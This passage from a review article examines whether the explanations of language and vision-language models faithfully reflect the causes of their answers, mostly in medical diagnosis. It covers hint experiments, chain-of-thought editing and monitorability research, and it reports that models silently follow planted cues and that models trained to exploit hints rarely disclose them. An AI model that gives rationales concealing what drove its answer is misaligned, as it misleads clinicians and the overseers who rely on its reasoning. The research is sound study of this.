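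With correct hints, all three models scored 99% or 100%, and the researchers found no rationale that mentioned the hint, even from the most open of the three models. Claude's correct answers included 11 questions that it had got wrong without the hint, and its rationales for these gave medical reasons. Correct hints are the experiment's closest equivalent to a shortcut that produces the right diagnosis.

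The same pattern appears outside medicine. Young describes an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Harmful hints may come up more often because they conflict with the evidence and so need explaining.

#### The position of the correct answer

Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, showing the models three worked examples before each question in which the correct answer was always option B. If the models had picked up this pattern, they would have chosen B too often when another option was correct. They wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases, and no rationale mentioned the position of the answer. This omission is not evidence of concealment, because the cue hardly influenced the answers.

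Oddly, Gemini got 80% right when the correct answer was at B and 97% right when it was somewhere else. The examples may have steered it away from B, and a measure of attraction to B would not detect that. Turpin and colleagues had found a clear effect of answer position in older models. Newer models may be more robust, or three examples may be too few to establish the pattern.

#### Removing the evidence a model cites

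In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues tested whether the models' answers depended on the evidence they cited. Each model listed up to five reasons and copied a phrase from the question to support each one. The researchers replaced these phrases in the question with a redaction mark, one at a time, and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer.

The researchers took this as a sign that the rationales were often unfaithful, partly because removing the evidence appeared to help more often than it hurt. But average accuracy fell for all three models. Removals corrected a wrong first answer 14% to 31% of the time and spoiled a right one 5% to 11% of the time, but the models had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct and 86 to 92 right ones to spoil. For ChatGPT-5, correcting 31% of 8 answers gains about 2.5 questions, while spoiling 5% of 92 loses about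 4.6.

In the deletion test by Bolla and colleagues, the small share of changed answers may understate how much the models used the evidence they cited, because case histories can repeat the same information. For example, after the researchers removed "recurrent bacterial infections" from a question about a baby boy, the next sentence still included his several hospital stays for bacterial infections.

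#### What physicians and lay people thought

In the last experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had the three models answer 30 questions posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 highest for medical accuracy, with an average of 4.0, compared with 3.7 for Claude and 3.5 for Gemini. They also rated it highest for completeness, at 4.2, compared with 3.2 for Claude and 3.0 for Gemini. The lay people rated all three models favorably and trusted ChatGPT-5 and Claude almost equally, at 4.0 and 3.9. The ChatGPT-5 replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

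The forum questions contained no planted cue, so the ratings measure how plausible the replies were, not how faithful they were. The ratings suggest that lay people would struggle to tell more accurate replies from less accurate ones, but ten people with an average age of about 25 are a small and unusual sample of patients.

### A larger medical test

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used 1,804 medical questions and seven kinds of hint. Some hints resembled situations in a clinic, such as a user suggesting a diagnosis or a prompt appealing to a clinical guideline. Others highlighted an option or referred to the model's own earlier answer. For each question, the researchers picked two options and wrote all seven kinds of hint for each, making 14 versions besides the original. Seven models answered every version, and another language model judged whether their rationales acknowledged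 the hints.

GPT-4o resisted the hints better than the open models but scored only 20% to 30% for acknowledgment. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored up to 84% and also had above-average resistance. The researchers could not score o4-mini-high for acknowledgment because it often declined to show its reasoning.

These figures are hard to interpret because of how the paper defines the acknowledgment score. As printed, the score is the share of *all* questions on which the model switched to the hinted option and mentioned the hint. By that formula, QwQ-32B could reach 84% only by following at least 84% of the hints, but it resisted hints well. Ji and colleagues probably divided by the number of switched answers instead. The uncertainty affects one of their main findings, that hints referring to a model's earlier answer lowered acknowledgment to below 10%. These hints rarely changed an answer,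 so the printed formula would give a low score even if every rationale mentioned them.

### Cues inside an image

A vision-language model can also follow a cue in the picture. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) compared cues in images with cues in text. They used 100 photographs of everyday scenes, each with two objects in colored boxes, and asked which object was closer to the camera.

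Some cues were in the text, such as a written hint or an asterisk beside one option. The researchers made similar cues for the image by writing the hint on the photograph or drawing a thicker box around one object. They made two versions of each question, one with the cue pointing to the correct answer and one with it pointing to a wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the two versions showed how strongly the cue affected the model. GPT-4.1 then classified each rationale by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned it without using it, or left it out.

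Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, including Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, mentioned cues far more often than the other models, which almost never did. Even these models mentioned cues in the image less often than cues in the text. They mentioned a hint written on the photograph fairly often, but hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right.

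Balasubramanian and colleagues hypothesize that models acknowledge cues that would sound like reasonable grounds for an answer. A person might say "I followed the hint", but would seem foolish saying "I chose the desk because its box was thicker". They have no theory of why the rates differ. If they are right, a medical model's rationale is unlikely to mention a scanner's marker or the position of a patient's shoulders, because these would be unreasonable grounds for a diagnosis.

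In some rationales, the model reasoned towards the correct answer and then abruptly chose the cued one, sometimes without explanation. A reader could notice this contradiction without knowing about the cue. These reversals were less common when the cue was in the image, so they would be least useful as a warning about the cues that models were least likely to mention.

### More acknowledgment, no fewer errors

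*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that mentions a misleading cue is less likely to be misled by it. The tests used computer-drawn colored shapes, recolored photographs and pairs of pictures to compare. None of the images were medical.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had to name the color of a shape. The researchers used 50 scenes for which it had answered correctly without cues. They added marks to the image that indicated a wrong color, then added a line of text indicating the same color.

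| Response | Image cue only | Image and text cues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong color, mentions a cue | 4 | 43 |
| Wrong color, mentions no cue | 40 | 6 |
| Avoids the wrong color, mentions a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Avoids the wrong color, mentions no cue | 3 | 1 |

The number of scenes where the model followed the cue without mentioning it fell from 40 to 6, while errors rose from 44 to 49. Someone who tracked only the silent errors would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was now wrong on almost every scene. The increase in errors is small and no longer statistically clear after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study, but errors did not fall.

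In the other models, a mention of a cue reveals little about the answer. When Qwen3.5-9B received both cues on 48 scenes, all 48 rationales mentioned at least one, but the model followed the cues in 24 scenes and resisted them in the other 24. A rationale can mention a cue to reject it ("the hint is wrong") as easily as to justify following it, so someone has to read the rest of the rationale.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also told the models to describe the visual evidence first and to acknowledge any cues. On 40 of the shape scenes, this reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent errors from 6 to 0, but the model still made 39 errors. On 65 photographs, its error rate rose from 83% to 95%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors increased in seven, decreased in three and stayed the same in two.

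Most of these models are small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. A few tests on newer commercial models gave mixed results. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 picture comparisons and mentioned none of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues on 20 of 42 shape scenes and mentioned a cue every time. The samples are too small, and the tests too different, to rank the models.

### Naming one cue and leaving out another

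When both cues were present, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong color in 49 scenes. In 35 of these, the rationale mentioned only the text. Three rationales mentioned only the marks on the image, five mentioned both and six mentioned neither. In total, 43 of the 49 rationales (88%) mentioned at least one cue, and 8 (16%) mentioned the image marks.

The text may have been enough to change the answer, in which case a rationale that mentioned only the text would be close to the truth. But the image marks alone had misled the model in 44 of 50 scenes, so they probably had some influence. The researchers did not check whether the model could identify the marks when asked, so it may not have recognized them as something separate to report.

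A medical rationale could mislead in the same way. Suppose a doctor writes "probably pneumonia" in the request for a chest X-ray, and the film carries the word PORTABLE. A model might answer "pneumonia" and give a rationale that mentions the doctor's suspicion but not the word on the film. The reader would be right to discount the answer a little, but might also assume that the rationale had disclosed everything unusual. Experimenters who plant several cues therefore need to score separately whether the rationale mentions each one.

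### Is it wrong to follow a hint, or to leave it out?

In ordinary life, a line that reads "the correct answer is B" is useful information. Developers train commercial models to follow instructions and use what people give them, and nothing in the exam prompts indicated that the hint might be false. The drop in accuracy that Afolabi and colleagues found therefore partly reflects the models' reliance on what the user told them. Doctors often take a colleague's suggestion seriously too, but a good doctor would notice when it contradicted the case history and would say so.

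Leaving a hint out of the rationale also matters less if the reader already knows about it. A doctor who typed "I think it's B" can guess why the model agreed. A suggestion buried in an old record or an image's metadata is more dangerous, because the doctor may take the model's answer as a second opinion when the model has only repeated the suggestion.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A few sentences can describe only a small part of a network's calculation, so any rationale has to leave things out, and what it does include may still have contributed to the answer.

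Zaman and Srivastava tested whether some rationales that seem unfaithful are only incomplete. They took questions on which a hint had changed the answer, had three small models write many rationales for each, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* rationales would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance approached 90% for one model with 16 rationales but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra rationales made little difference for hints in metadata or black squares beside an option. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that some of the rationales are only incomplete, though this explanation fits the professor's opinion much better than the subtler hints.

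Their result offers little comfort to someone who reads only one rationale. If each rationale has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one in 16 does is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A figure near 90% is therefore compatible with an 87% chance that any single rationale omits the hint. A doctor who reads a rationale without the hint will not learn what changed the answer, whether we call that rationale unfaithful or incomplete. The objection does show that the stated reasons may still have played a part when the hint is missing.

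### What counts as a mention?

The acknowledgment rate also depends on how acknowledgments are identified. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three detectors to the same 10,276 rationales from the 12 open models.

| Detector | All hints | Professor's suggestion | DeepSeek-R1, all hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching rules | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| The same rules, then three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
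| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

The methods disagree mostly because they check for different things. The word-matching rules look for any reference to the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the rationale presented the hint as a reason for the answer. A rationale might mention the professor in passing and then argue for the answer on other grounds, which would satisfy the word-matching rules but not Claude Sonnet 4's criterion. The choice of detector also changed which model ranked first. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 by the combined method but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4. The 39% that Chen and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1 came from another detector and different prompts, so it can't be compared directly with these figures.

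Afolabi and colleagues identified acknowledgments by matching phrases that contained "hint" or "hinted", so a rationale that referred to "the answer you provided" would not count. Their rules also excluded sentences in which "although" came before "hint", apparently to filter out rejections of the hint. This would exclude "Although the findings suggest A, the hint points to B", which does acknowledge the hint's influence. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found no mistakes, but they describe their rates as lower bounds.

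They also read only the short explanations in the models' replies. Many reasoning models first write a much longer chain of thought, which the user may never see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where open models had followed a wrong hint. Words related to the hint appeared in both texts in 32% of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55% and in neither in 12%. In 819 cases, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never used such a word in its visible answer.

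The 55% may be too high, because the search terms included common words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. Still, text from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini that Afolabi and colleagues could not read might have mentioned the hints. Those mentions would be a useful warning for a developer who can see the full reasoning, but they would not help a doctor who sees only the final explanation.

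### From planted cues to learned shortcuts

Experimenters know what a planted cue is and can remove it. The cue usually consists of words or a distinct mark, which a model can easily quote, and it gives information about only one question. A shortcut, by contrast, is learned from thousands of training images and stored in the network's weights. It may be a faint texture left by a scanner that the model cannot describe. A model that reliably mentioned planted cues might therefore fail to mention a learned shortcut.

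Young reports a result from Chen and colleagues that comes closer to learned shortcuts. They also studied models that had learned to exploit hints more often through reinforcement learning. These models mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases, well below the rates for hints that simply appeared in a question. But the hints were still visible in the prompt, so the models had learned to use hints rather than to associate an image with a diagnosis.

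The other result comes from Balasubramanian and colleagues, who tested two associations that models may have picked up from ordinary training data. The first was between water birds and watery backgrounds. All 12 models were more accurate when the background matched the bird, and one model's accuracy fell from 93% to 29% when it didn't. The models' rationales cited the background as a reason in 41% to 94% of the cases the researchers examined, so rationales can sometimes reveal a learned association.

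The second association was between blond hair and women. When asked whether a celebrity was blond, the models gave the person's gender as a reason only 0% or 1% of the time. Their accuracy differed by at most 10 percentage points between photographs that fitted the association and photographs that didn't, so the low rates may reflect little use of gender rather than concealment. The researchers could not change the gender in a photograph and keep everything else the same, so they could not tell which rationales had left out a real influence.

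Balasubramanian and colleagues did not train models on deliberately biased data. Searches of preprints found no study that trained a vision-language model on confounded medical images and checked whether its rationales mentioned the confounder. The searches did not cover medical journals, so such a study may exist.

A test could use the portable-scanner example. Researchers would train a model on films in which the word PORTABLE predicts pneumonia, then ask it for a diagnosis and a rationale for each film. They would erase the word, have the model diagnose the films again, and select those whose diagnosis changed. Then they would count how many of the original rationales for those films mentioned the scanner. They would also need to control what the model learned about writing rationales. If its training explanations came from radiology reports, which describe findings such as opacities,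 it might describe opacities regardless of what produced the diagnosis.

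## Does the diagnosis depend on the written reasoning?

A model usually writes its chain of thought before its diagnosis, so the diagnosis appears to depend on that reasoning. Researchers can test this by deleting half of the chain or putting mistakes in it. If the diagnosis stays the same, the model may have reached it some other way.

### How a rationale separates from the cause

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. It can learn from radiology reports which findings go with which diagnosis without learning to describe how it reaches its own diagnoses.

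Later training often does not correct this. Developers commonly train a reasoning model on long worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). In the second stage, the model receives a reward when its final answer passes a check. Unless developers also reward rationales for matching the image, a chain of reasoning that cites an opacity receives the same reward as one that cites the scanner, if both end in the right diagnosis.

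Rewards for the final reply can also affect the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that developers may train final replies to look good to a second model that scores them. The same network weights often produce both the reply and the chain of thought, so training one can change the other. A model rewarded for replies that sound like a careful doctor's might start writing its chain of thought in the same style.

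Training a model for correct answers can even favor ignoring the chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) considers a question easy enough for a model to answer without writing anything. If the chain contains a mistake, the model gets the question right only by ignoring the chain.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues looked for answers that form before the written reasoning begins. They gave five small open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible, and recorded each model's internal activity just before it wrote its first word of reasoning. For each model, they averaged this activity separately over the questions it went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no", then subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The more closely the activity on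 a new question matched this difference, the more likely the model should be to answer "yes".

On two of the four tasks, this measure predicted the final answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 for every model. It was weakest on logic problems (AUC 0.69 to 0.88), where writing out the reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite answer while the model was writing its reasoning. This often flipped the answer, and more often than an equally large push in a random direction. In one case, a model that had first answered correctly wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. In other cases, the model stated only true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Because the push continued throughout the reasoning, it may have changed some answers by changing what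 the model wrote. It also had little effect on the one reasoning model the researchers tried.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar when reasoning models chose whether to use a software tool. The choice could sometimes be detected in the model's internal activity before the first word of reasoning. Steering that activity toward the opposite choice changed the model's decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

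Much depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the written reasoning, and asked another language model to predict it from the text alone. On exam questions that mostly tested recall, the classifier did well from the start, long before the answer could be predicted from the text. On graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and generally improved together as the reasoning went on. Naming the disease that fits a textbook description is probably closer to the recall questions, and working through a long case with conflicting test results is closer to the science questions.

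These experiments don't establish when a model decides. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that just before a chain of reasoning names one of the options, the network's activity can reflect that option, which may not be the one the model finally chooses. Still, an early answer is plausible in the portable-scanner example, because a vision-language model has processed the whole film, including the word in the corner, before it writes its first word.

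### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several tests that change the written reasoning itself. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, none specifically medical.

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer after one sentence is the same as after six, the last five made no difference to it.
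- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had a language model reword the chain, in case the original phrasing carried information that a human reader would miss.
- They replaced the chain with dots, in case the model only needed the extra computation that comes with a longer text.

Rewording the chain hardly changed accuracy, and dots did not improve it, so where a chain helped, its content seems to have been the reason. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning. These models are long out of date, but Boppana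 and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty in much newer ones.

Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the decision can still be faithful. A doctor may recognize shingles at a glance and then explain that the rash is blistered and confined to one side of the body. If she recognized it by those features, her explanation is faithful, even though deleting it would not change her diagnosis.

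### An audit of 14 models on medical questions

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted these tests to medicine in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They tested 14 language models on 200 text-only questions from each of four medical benchmarks. Including some non-medical comparisons, the study produced about 364,000 responses. Nine were open general or medical models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two were small open reasoning models, and three were commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5).

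The researchers edited the chain of thought in 17 ways and the question in 13. Some of the question edits changed a clinical detail, for example by turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever", swapping the patient's sex, making a middle-aged patient a child or an elderly person, or reversing the severity of a disease. One benchmark question asks which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose acetazolamide again, and its new chain of thought still discussed acute mountain sickness.

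For edits to age, sex, negation and severity, Xu and colleagues recorded whether the model's new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether its answer changed. The table covers 10,615 edited questions given to the 11 open models.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

They call the 72.9% the *Chain-Decoupling Rate*:

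CDR = P(chain does not mention the edit and answer does not change).

Software identified mentions by searching for the new word, or for any negation when the edit was a negation. This could miss a chain that contained "a longer disease course" but not "chronic". When a language model instead judged each chain by its meaning, the overall rate was almost identical, at 74.3%.

Nine of the 11 models had rates between 68% and 96%. Two of the highest rates, 96% for BioMistral-7B and 89% for OpenBioLLM-8B, came from models whose chains averaged about 21 words, too short to mention much. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but it got only 24% of the questions right, and more than half of its answers changed without any mention of the edit. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a low rate of 51%, mainly because 36% of its answers changed without a mention. Its chains also mentioned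 the edit slightly more often than average.

Damaging the chain changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points for most models, and the median change was about zero. In a separate test, the nine open models without special reasoning training answered without a chain. The median model was 0.4 points more accurate that way, and Llama-3.1-8B was 12 points more accurate.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the chains are largely "decorative", meaning that they do not cause the answer. They distinguish this from the stronger claim, which they did not test, that the chains misdescribe what did cause it.

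### Should the edits have changed anything?

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions. For 98.5% of them, neither clinician thought the edit had clearly made a different answer correct. That figure includes questions that one or both considered ambiguous, and they agreed that the answer was plainly unaffected in only 60%. In about a quarter of the sample, the edit only added an irrelevant sentence, such as a note about the patient's coffee drinking, and was never meant to affect the answer.

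The review changes how the 72.9% should be read, because a model behaves properly when it keeps its answer after an edit that gives no reason to change it. Even the mountain sickness answer is defensible. According to the review article *Altitude hypoxia and hypoxemia*, acetazolamide is among the most effective drugs for treating the chronic form, although the exam question asked about prevention. But an unchanged answer may still be wrong, since the 11 open models got only 24% to 68% of the original questions right.

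A good chain can also leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer. Negation edits were possible in about 10% of the questions and severity edits in about 14%, so roughly three in five of the edits in the table changed only the patient's age or sex. A doctor explaining why a broken wrist needs a cast may have no reason to mention either. The mountain sickness chain is a clearer failure because it discussed the detail and got it wrong.

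Even in that failure, the answer may well have followed from the chain, since the chain was about acute mountain sickness and the model gave the right answer for that condition. The problem was that the chain didn't match the question. The 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed but the chain did not mention the edit are better evidence that something affected the answer without going through the written reasoning, though those chains may have changed in other ways.

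The two clinicians examined 75 answer changes, from a sample that also included the commercial models, and both judged ten of them harmful. In one, a model reclassified a patient who appeared to have sepsis from urgent to non-urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

The accuracy test can also miss changes that cancel out. If damaging the chain makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed. Xu and colleagues' own figures show that many answers did change. In the table below, accuracy with damaged chains is averaged over five kinds of edit.

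| Model | Accuracy, original chain | Accuracy, damaged chain | Answers changed by cutting the chain short | Answers changed by adding an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 53% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 50% | 26% | 16% |
| Med42-8B | 66% | 66% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68% | 67% | 17% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 66% | 11% | 3% |

The last column shows how easily any disturbance changes an answer. In the seven models with figures for both edits, cutting the chain short changed more answers than the irrelevant note did, by 8 to 18 percentage points. The chain therefore had some influence, and the test may understate it because the models continued writing from the cut and could restore the missing steps. Xu and colleagues have good evidence that the chains rarely improved these models' answers, but weaker evidence that the answers did not depend on the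 chains.

Written reasoning may also matter more in harder medical tasks. Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025, *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*) had three small models use lists of events from intensive-care records to work out which kinds of breathing support each patient had received, and in what order. Two of the models were most accurate when the prompt led them through a full series of reasoning questions, and the third did about equally well with or without the questions. The researchers also reviewed correct answers to prompts with no planted cue and found illogical justifications from all three models. The two reviewers often disagreed about which responses contained such errors, so the error rate is uncertain.

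### A rationale can affect the answer and still be incomplete

Suppose the word PORTABLE on a film makes a model more likely to describe a faint patch as an opacity. The model writes "opacity" and then diagnoses pneumonia. If an experimenter deletes the sentence about the opacity, the diagnosis changes, so the rationale did contribute. But the rationale leaves out the scanner label, which led the model to write "opacity".

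Zaman and Srivastava measured this kind of influence with causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect that a hint has through the chain from the effect it has directly. They first recorded the chain that a model wrote without a hint and the chain it wrote with one. Then they combined questions and chains in different ways and measured *p*, the probability that the model gave to the hinted answer:

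direct effect = p(hint in question, original chain) − p(no hint, original chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, chain written after the hint) − p(no hint, original chain).

Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10% when the model has neither the hint nor the reasoning chain it wrote after seeing the hint. If adding only the hint raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If adding only that chain raises it to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 points. Much of the hint's influence then passes through the chain, even if the chain never mentions the hint.

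When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of general-knowledge and science questions. The direct effect was usually larger for answers hidden in metadata, and the indirect effect was usually larger for black squares beside an option. They selected chains that did not seem to mention the hint, but their automated judge had caught only 31% of the mentions that people found, so some of these chains may have mentioned it.

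Deleting or corrupting a chain of thought tests whether it influences the answer, but a chain can pass this test while omitting the shortcut. Checking the argument for gaps may not help either, because a reader can follow the step from an opacity to pneumonia without noticing that the chain never mentions the scanner the model relied on. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring chains for "coverage", or whether they contain all the reasoning the model needed for its answer, and treats this as separate from faithfulness.

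### The reasoning models of 2026

The newest model Xu and colleagues tested came out in 2025, and their two reasoning models had only 8 billion parameters. For the three commercial models, they saved only the answers, so they could not calculate a Chain-Decoupling Rate. Those answers changed after 5% to 10% of the edits that altered clinical content. This fits the pattern in the open models, but it would also fit a model that reasoned well and kept its answer because the edits did not call for a different one.

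Outside researchers often can't run the full tests on the leading reasoning models of 2026. To corrupt a chain, they need its complete text and a way to make the model continue from the altered version, but companies often show only a summary or the final explanation. Some evidence comes from work on detecting misbehavior by AI agents. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models' chains are generally informative, though not perfectly, and that longer chains are usually more informative. But even if chains reveal an agent's plan to cheat on a task, they might still omit a scanner marker that affected a diagnosis.

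Models may also be writing down less of their reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports safety researchers' view that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that better pretraining and some changes to network design improve a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down. If a model can work out more of a diagnosis this way, even its complete chain of thought will reveal less about what caused the diagnosis.

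## Do clinicians notice when an explanation hides a shortcut?

A doctor using a diagnostic model sees one answer and one explanation, and has to decide how far to trust them. She can't erase a word from the film or corrupt the chain of thought to see what happens. She may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when available evidence contradicts it.

Most experiments on clinicians test whether they reject a wrong diagnosis. A shortcut that leads to the right diagnosis should be harder to notice, because nothing about the patient contradicts the answer. The results below therefore probably overstate how well clinicians would catch shortcuts in general.

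### A biased model with its shortcut on display

The most direct test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the respiratory failure.

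According to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, each clinician saw nine cases: two without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the chest X-ray with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction.

Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one of these models rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. *An Exploratory Study*, a later paper on urological images, mentions obesity as another built-in bias. The accuracy figures below come from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

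| Help the clinicians received | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With the biased models, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps reduced that drop by 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Most of the drop was in specificity, meaning the clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have.

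These heat maps left the shortcut visible. For patients over 80, they could highlight low bone density, a sign of age rather than pneumonia. Jabbour told MDedge that her team considered the maps obviously wrong and had expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model. An unfaithful map that highlighted the lungs would have given clinicians even less reason to doubt the model.

Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so many may not have known what to look for. Others may have dismissed a bright patch over a bone as imprecision, a reasonable guess since heat maps often miss the disease even when the model is right. The study was a web survey that involved no real patients, and radiologists might have read the maps better than the hospital clinicians did.

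*Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment, found that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they believed it came from an AI system or another person.

### Shuffled and uninformative explanations

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanation lists the ten items that most influenced the dose, such as recent blood glucose readings. The researchers corrupted these explanations without changing the recommended doses.

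Four junior and four senior clinicians first worked through 40 cases with genuine explanations. Without the AI, their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units. The difference fell to 1.01 units when they saw the AI's dose and 0.89 when they also saw its explanation, though the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Their average confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without the AI to 7.8 with its dose and 8.5 with both the dose and the explanation.

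For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that the listed factors carried the wrong contributions. Experts checked that the results were medically implausible. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

He and colleagues take this as evidence that poor explanations can do harm. But their measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it could also fall if a clinician noticed that the explanation was nonsense and became less sure. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the experiment can't show how many were misled and how many were rightly suspicious.

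In a study of intensive care, explaining an AI system's advice made almost no difference to what doctors prescribed. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases. Some came without advice, some showed what other doctors had prescribed, and some showed doses recommended by an AI system, with or without a list of the patient features that most influenced the recommendation.

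The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 milliliters an hour when shown alone and 85 when shown with the explanation, compared with prescriptions made without advice. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation. The researchers had not planted errors in the doses or the explanations. Because experts do not agree on the best treatment for such patients, the study measured influence rather than accuracy.

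Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. On average, the doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, but a doctor's rating did not predict how closely they followed the recommendations that came with explanations. Ratings are therefore weak evidence of what clinicians will do with an explanation, including the ratings that physicians gave the chatbots in the study by Afolabi and colleagues.

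One study measured how accurately 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain tumors on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review of 51 studies. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. When the heat map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The study used genuine SmoothGrad heat maps and ordinary AI predictions, with no planted errors.

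Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two studies, made matters worse in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one. In one of the unfavorable studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even though the researchers had deliberately included errors. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as explanations became more detailed.

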